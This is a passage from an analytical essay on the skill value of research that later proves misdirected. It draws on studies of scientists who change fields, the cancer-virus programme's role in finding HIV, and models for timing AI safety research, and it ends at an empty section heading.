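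Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new method is 20% better (γ = 1.2), s is 0.05, α is 0.5 and v is 0.25. An expert and a beginner on the old method would then expect these outputs:

| | Uncertainty about the old method | Next project, staying | Next project, switching | Project after that, having switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Beginner | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.09 |

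If both care only about the next project, the expert is right to stay with the inferior method and the beginner is right to switch. One project later the beginner has overtaken the expert, because practice can never raise her output on the old method above 0.95.

The expert's choice depends on how far ahead she looks. Over two projects, switching gives her a total of 1.92 and staying gives 1.87, so she would switch if she looked just two projects ahead. But if the new method were only 5% better, she would not make up her loss on the first project until the seventh, so an expert with five projects left before retirement would be right to stay.

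The expert's old skill helps at first. She produces 0.83 on her first project after the switch, compared with 0.54 for the beginner. The difference almost disappears by the next project, because one project teaches nearly everything there is to know about the new method. If the noise were ten times greater, about a third of her lead in knowledge would remain after one project. Scientists get slow and noisy feedback, so skill from an earlier problem may keep them ahead for longer than it would a factory worker, though they also take longer to acquire it.

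Everyone in the model knows which method is better, so it leaves out the hardest part of choosing a research direction. A scientist deciding whether to abandon a question usually has to guess whether another would be better.

### The pivot penalty

In this model, less skill survives a longer jump. If the expert skipped a method and moved two steps at once, her uncertainty would be 0.38, compared with 0.26 after one step. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in millions of papers and patents.

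They measured how far a scientist had moved by looking at references. For each paper they counted how often it cited each journal, which gives a list of numbers, r. They made a similar list, R, from the author's earlier papers, and calculated

distance = 1 − (r·R) / (|r|·|R|)

Here r·R is the sum of the products of the two lists' entries for each journal, and |r| and |R| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The distance is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the new paper cites none of them. Suppose a chemist used to take 80% of her references from one journal and 20% from another. If her new paper takes half its references from the first journal and half from one she has never cited, she has moved a distance of 0.31.

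The further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their papers had. About 7% of the papers closest to that work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. Hill and his colleagues call this the pivot penalty, and found that it has grown over the past five decades. Such a trend would follow from the burden of knowledge theory, proposed by team member Benjamin Jones.

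Some scientists who make big moves may do so because their old work was going badly, and they may have written weak papers anywhere. To test this, the team looked at events that scientists had not chosen. The COVID-19 pandemic drew people from many fields into one subject. Papers on the disease were highly cited on average, but they did worse when their authors' earlier work was further from the subject. Retractions pushed scientists away from their existing work by undermining results they had been building on. The penalty appeared in these cases too, and across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, and patterns of collaboration and funding.

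These checks make it hard to blame the penalty on weak scientists, but citations may fall even when skill survives, because readers in the new field don't know the author and may overlook a good paper. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have had little time to build the expertise or reputation that established scientists lose by moving. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of the penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive.

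The outsiders whom admissions committees admitted were less likely to graduate than their classmates, and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations. If the committees were simply prejudiced against outsiders, those they admitted would have cleared a higher bar and should have done better. Their results suggest that part of the penalty is a real lack of training, although the students may also have had less support.

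The pivot penalty compares a scientist who changes direction with one who stays, which in the invented example is the difference between 0.83 and 0.93. But a scientist whose old question has turned out to be worthless gains nothing by staying. The skill value of her earlier work is her advantage over someone who enters the new field without that experience, which is the difference between 0.83 and 0.54. Hill and his colleagues' comparison does not measure this advantage, which could be large even when the pivot penalty is large.

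### Physicists who moved and did well

Some physicists seem to benefit from changing direction. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (*Become a better you*, 2021) studied 14,726 authors who had each published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The papers carried subject codes, which the researchers grouped into 67 topics. They compared the topics of each author's first eight papers with those of the last eight, using the formula from Hill and his colleagues with topics in place of journals.

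Physicists who had moved further were more likely to have raised their citations per paper. Across groups sorted by distance moved, the correlation between distance and the share of physicists who improved was 0.78. Correlations between group averages can be high even when distance is a weak predictor for any one person. The result held after adjusting for the typical citations in each field, so moving into a popular topic did not explain it.

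How far physicists moved from their earlier research made no difference to how much faster they published, once the researchers allowed for the number of papers each had written. The two had seemed linked because physicists with long publication lists tend both to move further and to publish faster than they did as students.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things:

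- Hill and his colleagues judge each paper against what its author did before. The physics study averages over eight papers, so a few weak ones just after a move count for little.
- A physicist can end up far from where she started by many small steps, none of which would count as a large pivot. The physics data suggest that most big changes happen this way.
- Only people who had published enough in the new area could enter the physics sample. Those who tried to move and failed are missing, as the researchers themselves warn, and so is anyone who moved to biology and stopped writing for physics journals.
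- The physics study measures improvement relative to an author's own earlier papers. Physicists whose early work attracted few citations had more reason to move and also more room to improve.

A third measure, how often researchers change topic between one paper and the next, gives a different result again. Yu, Szymanski and Jia discuss a 2019 study by Zeng and co-authors, also of physicists, in which the most cited tenth changed topic less often than the rest. A physicist who writes eight papers on one topic and then eight on another changes direction completely with only one switch, whereas alternating between the two throughout would mean constant switching with no change of direction. The success of people who moved once and then settled is what we'd expect if a move sets them back at first and the new skill helps them later.

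The researchers suggest that physicists improve by applying their existing expertise to a new field's problems. That would be the most valuable kind of skill transfer, but physicists might also improve because they left a declining topic for a better one, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Mathematicians crowded out of their fields

The influx of mathematicians from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s shows what researchers lose by changing fields. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed American mathematicians who had started their careers in one of the ten fields most popular in the Soviet Union, such as partial differential equations. After 1992 these mathematicians faced new competitors but also had new colleagues to learn from.

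Many of them left. Before the Soviet collapse, a later paper by one of these mathematicians had a 30–35% chance of being outside the ten fields, and by 2005 the chance had reached about 50%. Let g be the influx's net effect on a mathematician's productivity in the old field, and C the cost of moving. Someone who had preferred the old field should leave only if

g < −C

Borjas and Doran therefore conclude that for most of the people who left, the harm from competition must have exceeded the benefit of the new ideas by more than they lost by changing research direction.

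Mathematicians who changed fields took longer to publish their next paper. Before the influx, those in Soviet-style fields published again after an average of 0.8 years if they stayed and 1.1 years if they went outside. The 1.1-year average includes people returning to a subject they already knew. A first-ever paper outside the Soviet-style fields took 2.3 years before the influx and 5.1 years after it. For mathematicians moving into Soviet-style fields, the wait for a first paper there rose from 2.2 years to 3.4.

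Borjas and Doran think some of the extra delay came from congestion, as many people tried to move into the same areas at once. Some of the increase probably has other causes, since people who found it easy to move may have done so before 1992. When they compared each mathematician with their own record at other times and adjusted for the calendar year, the extra delay for those leaving Soviet-style fields, relative to the others, was about a year. If a whole research community abandons a direction together, its members may face similar congestion.

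The physicists who changed direction didn't seem to lose any time, but the physics study measured time from the first paper in each set of eight. If a physicist spent two years retraining before her first paper in a new area, those two years could fall between sets and not be counted.

The most productive mathematicians were the least likely to leave their research areas. Among those who had published about 3.5 papers a year, the top 1%, the influx of Soviet mathematicians hardly changed the chance of moving to an unfamiliar area. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the expert also stays where she is, because she has more to lose by moving. Borjas and Doran favour a different explanation, that the best mathematicians gained the most from their new Soviet colleagues. They point out that highly productive mathematicians who did move lost less time than others, so having more to lose is unlikely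 to be why the rest stayed.

### The hunt for cancer viruses

The American search for human cancer viruses is a well-known case of a misdirected programme that proved useful elsewhere. According to *The Search for Cancer Viruses 1966* (2019), by the historian Robin Scheffler, the viral theory was the latest version of an old idea that cancer might be contagious. Scheffler also wrote *A Contagious Cause*, a book on the search.

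The theory was plausible because researchers had known since the early 1900s that some viruses cause tumours in chickens. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program to develop a vaccine. According to MIT News's account of Scheffler's book, cancer virus research over the next 15 years cost more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the Human Genome Project. Scheffler told *The Cancer Letter*, in an article on the Cancer History Project website, that many people compared the programme to a Moonshot, but that people disagreed about whether its target existed.

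The programme did not find a virus behind the common cancers of the breast, lung or colon, and no vaccine against cancer in general followed. The theory was partly right, since infections are now thought to cause nearly one in six cancers, according to MIT's description of the book *A Contagious Cause* (2025). But several viruses and bacteria cause these cancers, and HTLV-1, the human cancer virus most closely tied to this line of work, causes a rare leukaemia with only 3,600 new cases in 2018, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*.

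People who worked on the programme had to change direction even before it ended. *Steve Oroszlan*, a colleague's memoir of the biochemist, describes a laboratory that the programme supported. The group had built tools to search human cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, which cause tumours in newborn hamsters. When it found none, it could not justify more work on these viruses and moved quickly to retroviruses, whose genes are made of RNA.

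In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore, working separately, discovered that retroviruses use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy their RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Laboratories could then detect any retrovirus, even an unknown one, by testing for the enzyme. In *1984—Discovery of the First Anti-HIV Drug, Suramin*, the virologist Erik De Clercq recalls building such a test in Belgium in 1971, using a mouse leukaemia virus. The researcher supplies the enzyme with radioactive building blocks, separates out any new DNA with acid, and measures the radioactivity. A high count means the enzyme is active.

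De Clercq used the test to look for drugs that block reverse transcriptase, and found that suramin, an existing compound, blocked it strongly. Sol Spiegelman's group had found the enzyme in every cancer it examined and concluded that the enzyme was responsible. De Clercq therefore gave suramin to mice with leukaemia. The drug didn't help them, and he lost interest, as he relates in *Sixty Years at the Rega Institute*. He published the enzyme results only because Robert Gallo, of the National Cancer Institute, encouraged him to during a visit in 1977.

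Gallo needed to grow large numbers of human T cells, a type of white blood cell, to search for human retroviruses. In 1976 his laboratory identified a natural substance, now called interleukin-2, that keeps T cells growing in a dish. In 1980 it reported HTLV-1, the first known human retrovirus.

Doctors recognised AIDS, a collapse of the immune system, in 1981. In early 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris took T cells from a patient at risk of the disease, grew them with interleukin-2, and tested the fluid for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme found in retroviruses. Barré-Sinoussi had learned the method on viruses that cause cancer in mice. The enzyme appeared after about two weeks. In 1984 Gallo's laboratory published strong evidence that this type of virus, now called HIV, causes AIDS, along with a way to grow it in quantity. A blood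 test followed in 1985.

Also in 1984, Sam Broder of the National Cancer Institute telephoned De Clercq about suramin. It became the first compound known to block HIV in the laboratory, though it did not help patients. Like suramin, the first approved HIV drug, AZT, blocks reverse transcriptase. Jerome Horwitz had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it failed.

Laboratories identified HIV as the cause of AIDS within about three years, using a test for the enzyme reverse transcriptase and a cell-growing method developed for cancer research. *Retroviral Antisense Transcripts and Genes* credits the discovery of reverse transcriptase with a key role in finding HIV and developing drugs against it. If the epidemic had begun in 1961, nobody would have had the test, and the search would presumably have taken much longer.

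Skill's share of the credit is less clear. AZT and suramin were existing results that anyone could have used, so their usefulness was direct value that arrived late and for a different problem. Temin and Baltimore might have found the enzyme without a large virus programme. The skill value lay in the many laboratory staff who knew how to grow T cells, run the enzyme test and recognise a false positive. Luck also played a large part, because AIDS happened to come from a retrovirus. If the cause had been a bacterium, the same people would have had little advantage over other microbiologists.

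### From HIV vaccines to COVID-19 trials

More than thirty years of trials had not produced an HIV vaccine by 2020, but they had left the United States with a network of clinics, laboratories and statisticians experienced in running large vaccine trials, and the government built its COVID-19 Prevention Network largely on it. Moderna began a trial with a planned 30,000 volunteers in July 2020, about six months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

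The failed search for one vaccine evidently helped the trials of others. It is hard to estimate how much this contributed to their speed, because governments also spent enormous sums, the virus was spreading so fast that trials reached an answer quickly, and the vaccines drew on years of other work.

Scientists without such preparation also rushed to study COVID-19. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of them may have lacked the right background, and that hurried work may have low validity.

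### When expertise misleads

People tell the story of the cancer viruses because it ended well. If a hundred large programmes failed in their original purpose and five turned out to be crucial for something else, historians would write books about the five, and readers might conclude that failed programmes usually prove useful. A fairer test would follow every large programme under way in 1964, including those whose methods nobody wanted afterwards.

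We should also expect expertise to sometimes make people worse at the next problem. Well-documented examples are hard to find, probably because people leave little record of the discoveries they miss. The cancer virus story contains two minor ones. Spiegelman's group had a sensitive new test and found the enzyme wherever it looked, but the enzyme's presence did not show that a virus had caused the cancer. De Clercq based an experiment on the assumption that it did. The experiment failed, and he then ignored suramin for years.

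In May 1983 Gallo's laboratory published evidence that pointed to HTLV, the family of viruses it had discovered, as a possible cause of AIDS. But HTLV-1 makes T cells multiply, whereas AIDS destroys them. Gallo's experience had led him to the right broad class of virus but the wrong member of it. The Paris team, whose paper appeared in the same issue of *Science*, used the same techniques and avoided this error. Gallo's group corrected it within a year.

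### Which skills carry over

Techniques for measuring and handling things seem to transfer better than beliefs about a subject. The enzyme test worked equally well whether or not retroviruses caused human cancer, and T cells grew in interleukin-2 whatever researchers hoped to find in them. The clinics that had tested HIV vaccines could enrol volunteers and track infections for any vaccine. Similarly, Danzon and her colleagues found that drug companies gained from experience of trials in general, but gained nothing extra from experience of the same type of disease.

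Knowledge of a field's literature and people probably transfers worst. Hill and his colleagues measure distance by the journals a scientist cites, so the penalty they find for changing direction reflects lost familiarity with a literature more than lost technique. A mathematician can use the same method of proof in two fields that never cite each other, but would still need time to learn which theorems people in the new field want proved. Contacts seem to matter too, since a well-placed recommendation letter helps doctoral applicants.

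It is less clear whether judgement about experiments carries over. The Swedish heart specialists kept their judgement longer than their speed, but they treated the same disease throughout, so their records don't show whether it would survive a change of subject. A habit of checking for contamination should be useful in any laboratory, but knowing which surprising results to believe may depend on years spent with one kind of virus, as Gallo's error suggests.

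Techniques also go out of date. Among Jain's biotechnology inventors, experience more than four years old seemed to add nothing to speed, but the enzyme test was still useful more than a decade after its invention. One reason may be that Barré-Sinoussi in Paris and Gallo's group in the United States had kept using it on cancer viruses until AIDS appeared, so nobody had to relearn it.

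## How do models of research timing count the skill gained from early work?

Someone deciding whether to start work on a distant problem has to guess what the findings and the skill gained will be worth. Nobody planning cancer research in 1964, for example, could have known that its methods would help find HIV. Several researchers have developed arguments and models for this decision, mostly about risks from advanced AI. These usually count skill as part of a larger quantity or leave it out.

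### Ord's case for waiting, and his exceptions

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asks when people should work to protect humanity from threats to its survival. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on. This nearsightedness lowers the value of specific early work.

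Ord describes four effects that favour working earlier:

- Course setting means changing the direction of a whole effort, which pays more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement means gaining abilities, such as those from a university degree, which are worth more with a longer career ahead.
- Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. An hour spent persuading others to join a cause might lead to a hundred hours of later work.
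- Serial depth matters when work has to happen in stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so that extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this one, because the business examples he knows suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

He concludes that people should concentrate first on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the specific-risk research for later decades. He thinks it quite plausible that research on specific risks done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value.

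An early project can be worth less than a tenth of a later one without extreme assumptions. Suppose the early project has an even chance each of concerning the right risk, taking the right approach, and being something others would not have done anyway. If later tools would also halve the labour, the early project is worth a sixteenth of the later one.

Ord was also assuming a long wait. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. (In March 2026 Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, gave 2038 as his own median for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.)

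Research skill could count as self-improvement, but Ord limits that category to lasting gains that need little upkeep. Some research skill may not qualify, since the Swedish heart specialists' speed and the biotechnology inventors' experience both seemed to fade without recent practice. Judgement may last longer, though the evidence for that is limited.

Ord allows that early research on specific risks can be worthwhile for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. His examples are finding out whether a risk is credible, winning academic respect and attracting donors; they don't include researchers getting better at research by doing it.

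His reasons for expecting early work to be wasted don't all apply to skill. If other people would have done the work anyway, the findings add nothing, but the researcher has learned just as much. If she chose the wrong approach to the right risk, she may keep most of her techniques and her knowledge of the subject. She keeps less if she chose the wrong risk. Later tools that replace her methods may make both her findings and her skill obsolete. In the invented example, the chance that others would have done the work halves the direct value but doesn't reduce the skill value. Discounting the whole project to a sixteenth would therefore undercount the skill she gained.

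### Early AI or late AI?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed with much of this but saw more reason for early research on specific risks. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he pointed out that only people working now can prepare for human-level AI if it arrives soon, while many others will have time to prepare if it arrives late. He compared a little extra work on two problems, making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years (S) and making it safe if it arrives in 20 to 70 years (L).

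The value of extra work on problem X is the chance p(X) that we will face the problem, multiplied by the chance m(X) that the extra work solves it:

v(X) = p(X)·m(X)

Nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and a single extra year is worth a hundred times more in the first case. This gives

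m(X) = n(X)/r(X)

where r(X) is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline, and n(X) is how relevant work done now will be. Nearsightedness lowers n(X). The comparison between the two problems becomes

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

To put numbers on this, Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others:

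| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI compared with late AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early compared with late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive, compared with the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the late problem, compared with the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early AI is worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI. The ratio would be 0.12 using all the lowest guesses and about 150 using all the highest.

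The first model assumes that extra work now has no influence on how much work other people do later. In his second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes the opposite, that work on each problem attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher for good. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. What matters is how large a percentage one extra year adds, which depends on how much work people have done already. The comparison is then

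v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

where h(X) is the work done on problem X so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about half as much again as work on early AI. He expects the truth to lie between the two results.

Neither model has a term for skill. In the second, early work increases the amount of later work by attracting attention. A problem that fifty experienced people had worked on for ten years would count the same as one that five hundred beginners had worked on for one year.

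If both kinds of work taught the same skills, counting those skills would move the ratio of the two options' values closer to 1 without changing which option was better. Suppose a year of work on late AI has a direct value of 1, and a year on either problem also builds skill worth 1. The first model's ratio then falls from 3.3 to 4.3/2, or about 2.2, and the second model's rises from 0.66 to 0.83.

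Skill could also reduce the waste when people prepare for the wrong date. In Cotton-Barratt's models, work aimed at early AI is worth nothing if AI comes late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, observes that such work builds a research community that could move on to other problems. It doesn't estimate how much of that community's skill would transfer.

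Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One advantage of the later dates is that money, researchers and knowledge have longer to compound, partly because researchers can train other researchers. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

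The note's advice also depends on who already has skill. It suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably aim at the earlier dates, when there would be little time to train anyone else, while funders should aim nearer 2035. This implies that past practice is most valuable if AI comes soon and new practice if it comes late. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its conclusions.

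### Research as a stock

Another approach is to treat research as something a community accumulates, like capital. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly a funder should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, turn out well. A single funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The stock of research, R, changes according to

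dR/dt = x^η·R^α + λR

Here x is yearly spending on research. They set η at 0.3, so doubling spending raises the year's new research by only about 23%. The exponent α determines whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows, as φ does in the idea production function. The last term is the research lost each year because people forget it or it stops being relevant, so λ is normally negative.

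Cook and Corlouer's variable R comes closer to including skill than anything in Cotton-Barratt's models. It covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the community controls. Cook and Corlouer measure it in quality-adjusted effort, so an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's.

A single number, R, can't show whether a project added findings or skill. If two teams spend the same amount, and one produces a useful theorem while the other produces only three capable researchers, the equation adds the same amount to R for each. The equation also can't represent a team whose findings become useless while its members remain skilled, because the same rate of decay, λ, applies to the whole stock.

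They chose λ by guessing that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050. If 30% of the stock remains after 38 years, λ is ln(0.3)/38, or about −0.032. (The published text misprints this as −0.12, which is the value for 1%.) They settled on −0.03, a half-life of about 23 years, with a 90% interval from −0.2 to −0.01.

That rate of loss seems slow. The year 2050 was 28 years away in 2022, not 38, and a λ of −0.03 leaves 43% of the stock after 28 years, more than their highest guess. A slower loss might still be right for the whole stock, since not all safety research concerns language models. But the skill in that stock probably fades faster than the knowledge, since a published proof can last indefinitely.

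Cook and Corlouer set α at zero, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 1. The evidence on whole fields doesn't settle its sign either. Cook and Corlouer suggest that α could be positive because a growing field learns to split problems into parts or attracts better people. It could be negative because progress depends on a few hard questions, or because newcomers need longer to catch up. They don't mention that the same people might get better with practice, which would be another reason for a positive α.

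Learning by doing should favour early spending, since research done this year makes next year's cheaper. Cook and Corlouer found that the best plan had more spending at the start when they raised α to 0.5, but also when they lowered it to −0.5. They describe the second result as more surprising and leave it for later work.

Changing α from 0.5 to −0.5 may change more than the effect of experience. If the stock R is 100 units, R^α is 10 when α is 0.5 and 0.1 when α is −0.5. Unless something else in the calculation compensates, the same money buys a hundred times as much research from the first day when α is 0.5. If the model favors early spending at both values, that result is hard to read as evidence for or against learning.

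Overall, Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases, when the actual figure was at most 3%. The recommendation depends on about 40 inputs. Cook, who made the estimates, says that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, sometimes no more. The published equation for the chance that AGI goes well is also upside down. It should be

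Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

where S is how prepared the community is, S₀ is the level that gives an even chance, and l is how steeply the chance rises around that level. The printed version leaves out the division and gives values above 1, which can't be probabilities.

The funder can invest the money instead of spending it on research, and Cook and Corlouer expect the investment to grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. A researcher can't save her labour in the same way, so their results are more useful for deciding when to fund research than for deciding how she should use her year.

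### Work that uses skill up

Cook and Corlouer also built a second model in which skill has a more prominent place. Here the community has a stock K of "things that grow", including skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It can spend this capacity at a rate x on work that directly reduces the risk, which they call crunching:

dK/dt = ρ·K − x

The growth rate ρ is 40% a year at first and falls to 20%. Direct work keeps about 60% of its value after a year and 37% after two. The best plan is therefore to build capacity and save most of the crunching for the years around AGI's likely arrival. The community should crunch with no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and with 5–10% if it is 2030.

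In this equation, doing research uses up skill, which is the opposite of learning by doing. A community might lose capacity by crunching, for example if its members burn out or stop training newcomers. But people who spend a year running experiments usually get better at it.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, partly concedes this. He separates crunching from investing in capacity through training, hiring and some types of research, but adds that many crunch-like activities may also build the skills people will need later. A small change to the equation would allow for this:

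dK/dt = ρ·K − (1 − β)·x

where β is the share of the capacity spent on direct work that comes back as skill. If β is 0.5, each unit of direct work costs half as much capacity, and early work becomes more attractive. If β reaches 1, direct work costs nothing and there is no reason to hold back. The advice to wait therefore depends on β being well below 1, and Cook and Corlouer's version sets it to zero.

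Two more recent models leave out human skill for a different reason. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge, S, grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s)

where F is the capability of the company's best AI, s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, σ is how much a month of safety research yields at that capability, and y adjusts for a larger or smaller share. Research may yield more later, when better AI can help with it, and late knowledge has less time to become outdated. But waiting leaves the earlier AI systems unprotected.

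The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), favours early safety research when the computing power comes from customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. In its main scenario, moving extra computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That scenario is based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements.

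In Gan's equation, past knowledge makes every later system safer but doesn't make later research faster. The stock of knowledge also starts at zero for every company. A company with ten years of safety research could differ from a beginner only by having a higher yield, σ, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

### Giving skill its own term

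None of these works contains a formula for what one early year of research is worth when its direct value and its skill value are separate. The following one is a simple illustration and comes from no published source:

V = r + τ·g·[(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^T]

V is the value of one early year of research, and the unit is a year of well-aimed research at the researcher's present productivity. The other symbols are:

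- r, the direct relevance of the early year's findings, where 1 means that they are as useful as a well-aimed year's;
- g, the rise in her yearly output that comes from one year of practice;
- τ (tau), the transfer, or the share of that rise which still applies to the problem she later works on;
- δ (delta), the share of the remaining gain that fades each year;
- T, the number of years she can use the skill before it's too late to help.

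Suppose r is 0.1, roughly Ord's figure, and that a year's practice makes her 10% more productive, half of it transfers, and a tenth of the gain fades each year. These are guesses, chosen to be easy to follow. The results depend heavily on how much time is left:

| Years left | Direct value | Skill value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
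| 25 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

With two years left, the findings and the skill are worth about the same. With three or more left, the skill is worth more, and with ten left it is worth about three times as much. In the ten-year case, counting only the findings would value the year at 0.1 instead of 0.39. With 25 years left, the shorter of the two waits Ord assumed in 2014, the skill is worth about four times as much as the findings.

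In general, skill value exceeds direct value when

τ·g·[(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^T] > r

With these numbers, the sum in brackets can never exceed 9, however long the wait, so the skill value can't exceed 0.45. If r were 0.5, because the researcher already had a fairly good idea of the problem, the findings would always matter more than skill. Nearsightedness makes r small mostly when the problem is far away. T is also large then, so skill matters most when specific findings matter least.

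With ten years left, the skill gained from early work is worth more than the findings if at least 17% of it transfers to later work. Evidence on researchers who change direction suggests that techniques often transfer at least that well, but familiarity with a literature may not. With two years left, about 58% of the skill would have to transfer.

### What could lower the skill value

Skill may fade faster than a tenth a year. If it kept its full value for four years and then disappeared, as the best fit for Jain's inventors would suggest, the sum would be 4. The skill would then be worth 0.2, still twice as much as the findings, for any wait of four years or more.

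If one in ten researchers leaves the field each year, in addition to the fading of skill, the skill value over ten years falls from 0.29 to 0.19. This may overstate the loss, because the formula ignores any teaching that researchers do before they leave.

Uncertainty about the deadline also lowers the value of skill. If there's an even chance that 2 or 18 years are left, an average of 10, the skill is worth 0.23, compared with 0.29 if exactly 10 years were certain to be left. The extra years in the long case come after much of the gain has faded, so they don't make up for the years lost in the short case. A funder who puts the average date into the formula will therefore slightly overvalue skill.

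The gain g varies far more between people than the table allows. If scientists learned from years of research at the rate Wright's aircraft factories learned from building airplanes, a scientist's second year would be 25% more productive than her first, but her eleventh only 3% more productive than her tenth. With ten years left and the other numbers unchanged, the early year would be worth about 0.83 for the beginner and 0.19 for the veteran. In terms of skill, early research that may be misdirected is therefore worth much more when newcomers do it.

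But the beginner's figure is too high, because she would have learned anyway. Compare two scientists on this curve who both work on the right problem for the next ten years, one of whom had an extra year of practice first. For simplicity, assume that all of the skill transfers and none fades. The first scientist's ten years are as productive as the second to eleventh years of a career, and the other's are as productive as the first to tenth. Nine of the years are the same for both, so the whole advantage is the eleventh year minus the first:

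11^0.32 − 1 ≈ 1.16

The advantage is worth 1.16 years of a beginner's work. If the 25% gain had lasted in full for ten years, it would have been worth 2.5 years. The advantage is less than half that size because the second scientist catches up, as the beginner does in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model. Catching up matters less if she can't start later, for instance because the field will hire only experienced people by then.

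### Is early research better than training?

A total of 0.39 is well below 1, so a funder might reasonably prefer to pay for a well-aimed year of research later, as Ord recommends. The researcher can't make that choice, because she will have her later years in any case. For her, the right comparison is between early research and some other use of the same year.

One alternative is general training, such as a year of statistics and programming. It produces no findings, so r is zero, but more of what she learns should transfer. Suppose that τ is 0.9 and that a year of training builds as much skill as a year of research. With ten years left, training is worth 0.53 and research 0.39. With two years left, training is worth 0.15 and research 0.19. The two are about equal with three years left, and training is better for any longer wait.

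The assumption that training builds skill as fast as research is doubtful, since boot camps didn't seem to help doctoral students. With ten years left, training is better only if it builds skill at least three quarters as fast as research does. It may easily do so for a beginner who lacks basic mathematics, but probably not for a trained scientist taking one more course.

People could also do research in a mature field, where experienced colleagues can point out mistakes and experiments give quick answers. A year of this may contribute nothing to the distant problem, but if the feedback doubled g to 0.2 and half the skill transferred, the year would be worth 0.59 with ten years left. To compete with this, early work on the distant problem has to produce relevant findings or teach skills that people can't learn elsewhere. Pisano's biotechnologists were learning skills of this kind, because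 the theory in their field was too weak for them to learn the work beforehand.

The choice of project also matters. Suppose a researcher with ten years left can choose between a project with an r of 0.1 and a τ of 0.5, and another that is half as relevant but teaches more general techniques, so that τ is 0.7. The first is worth 0.39 and the second 0.46. With two years left, the more relevant project is worth slightly more, 0.19 compared with 0.17.

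## Did early AI safety work build skill that later work used?

To show that early AI safety research had skill value, we would need evidence that it helped the people who did it do better work later. If other people later use an old method, that is direct value arriving late, as it was with the drug AZT. Even when the same people did the later work, they might have learned as much elsewhere, and we don't know how they would have done after a few years of ordinary machine learning research instead. The evidence consists of a few histories, researchers' accounts of their own work, and surveys of people who went through training programmes.

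### Learning from human preferences

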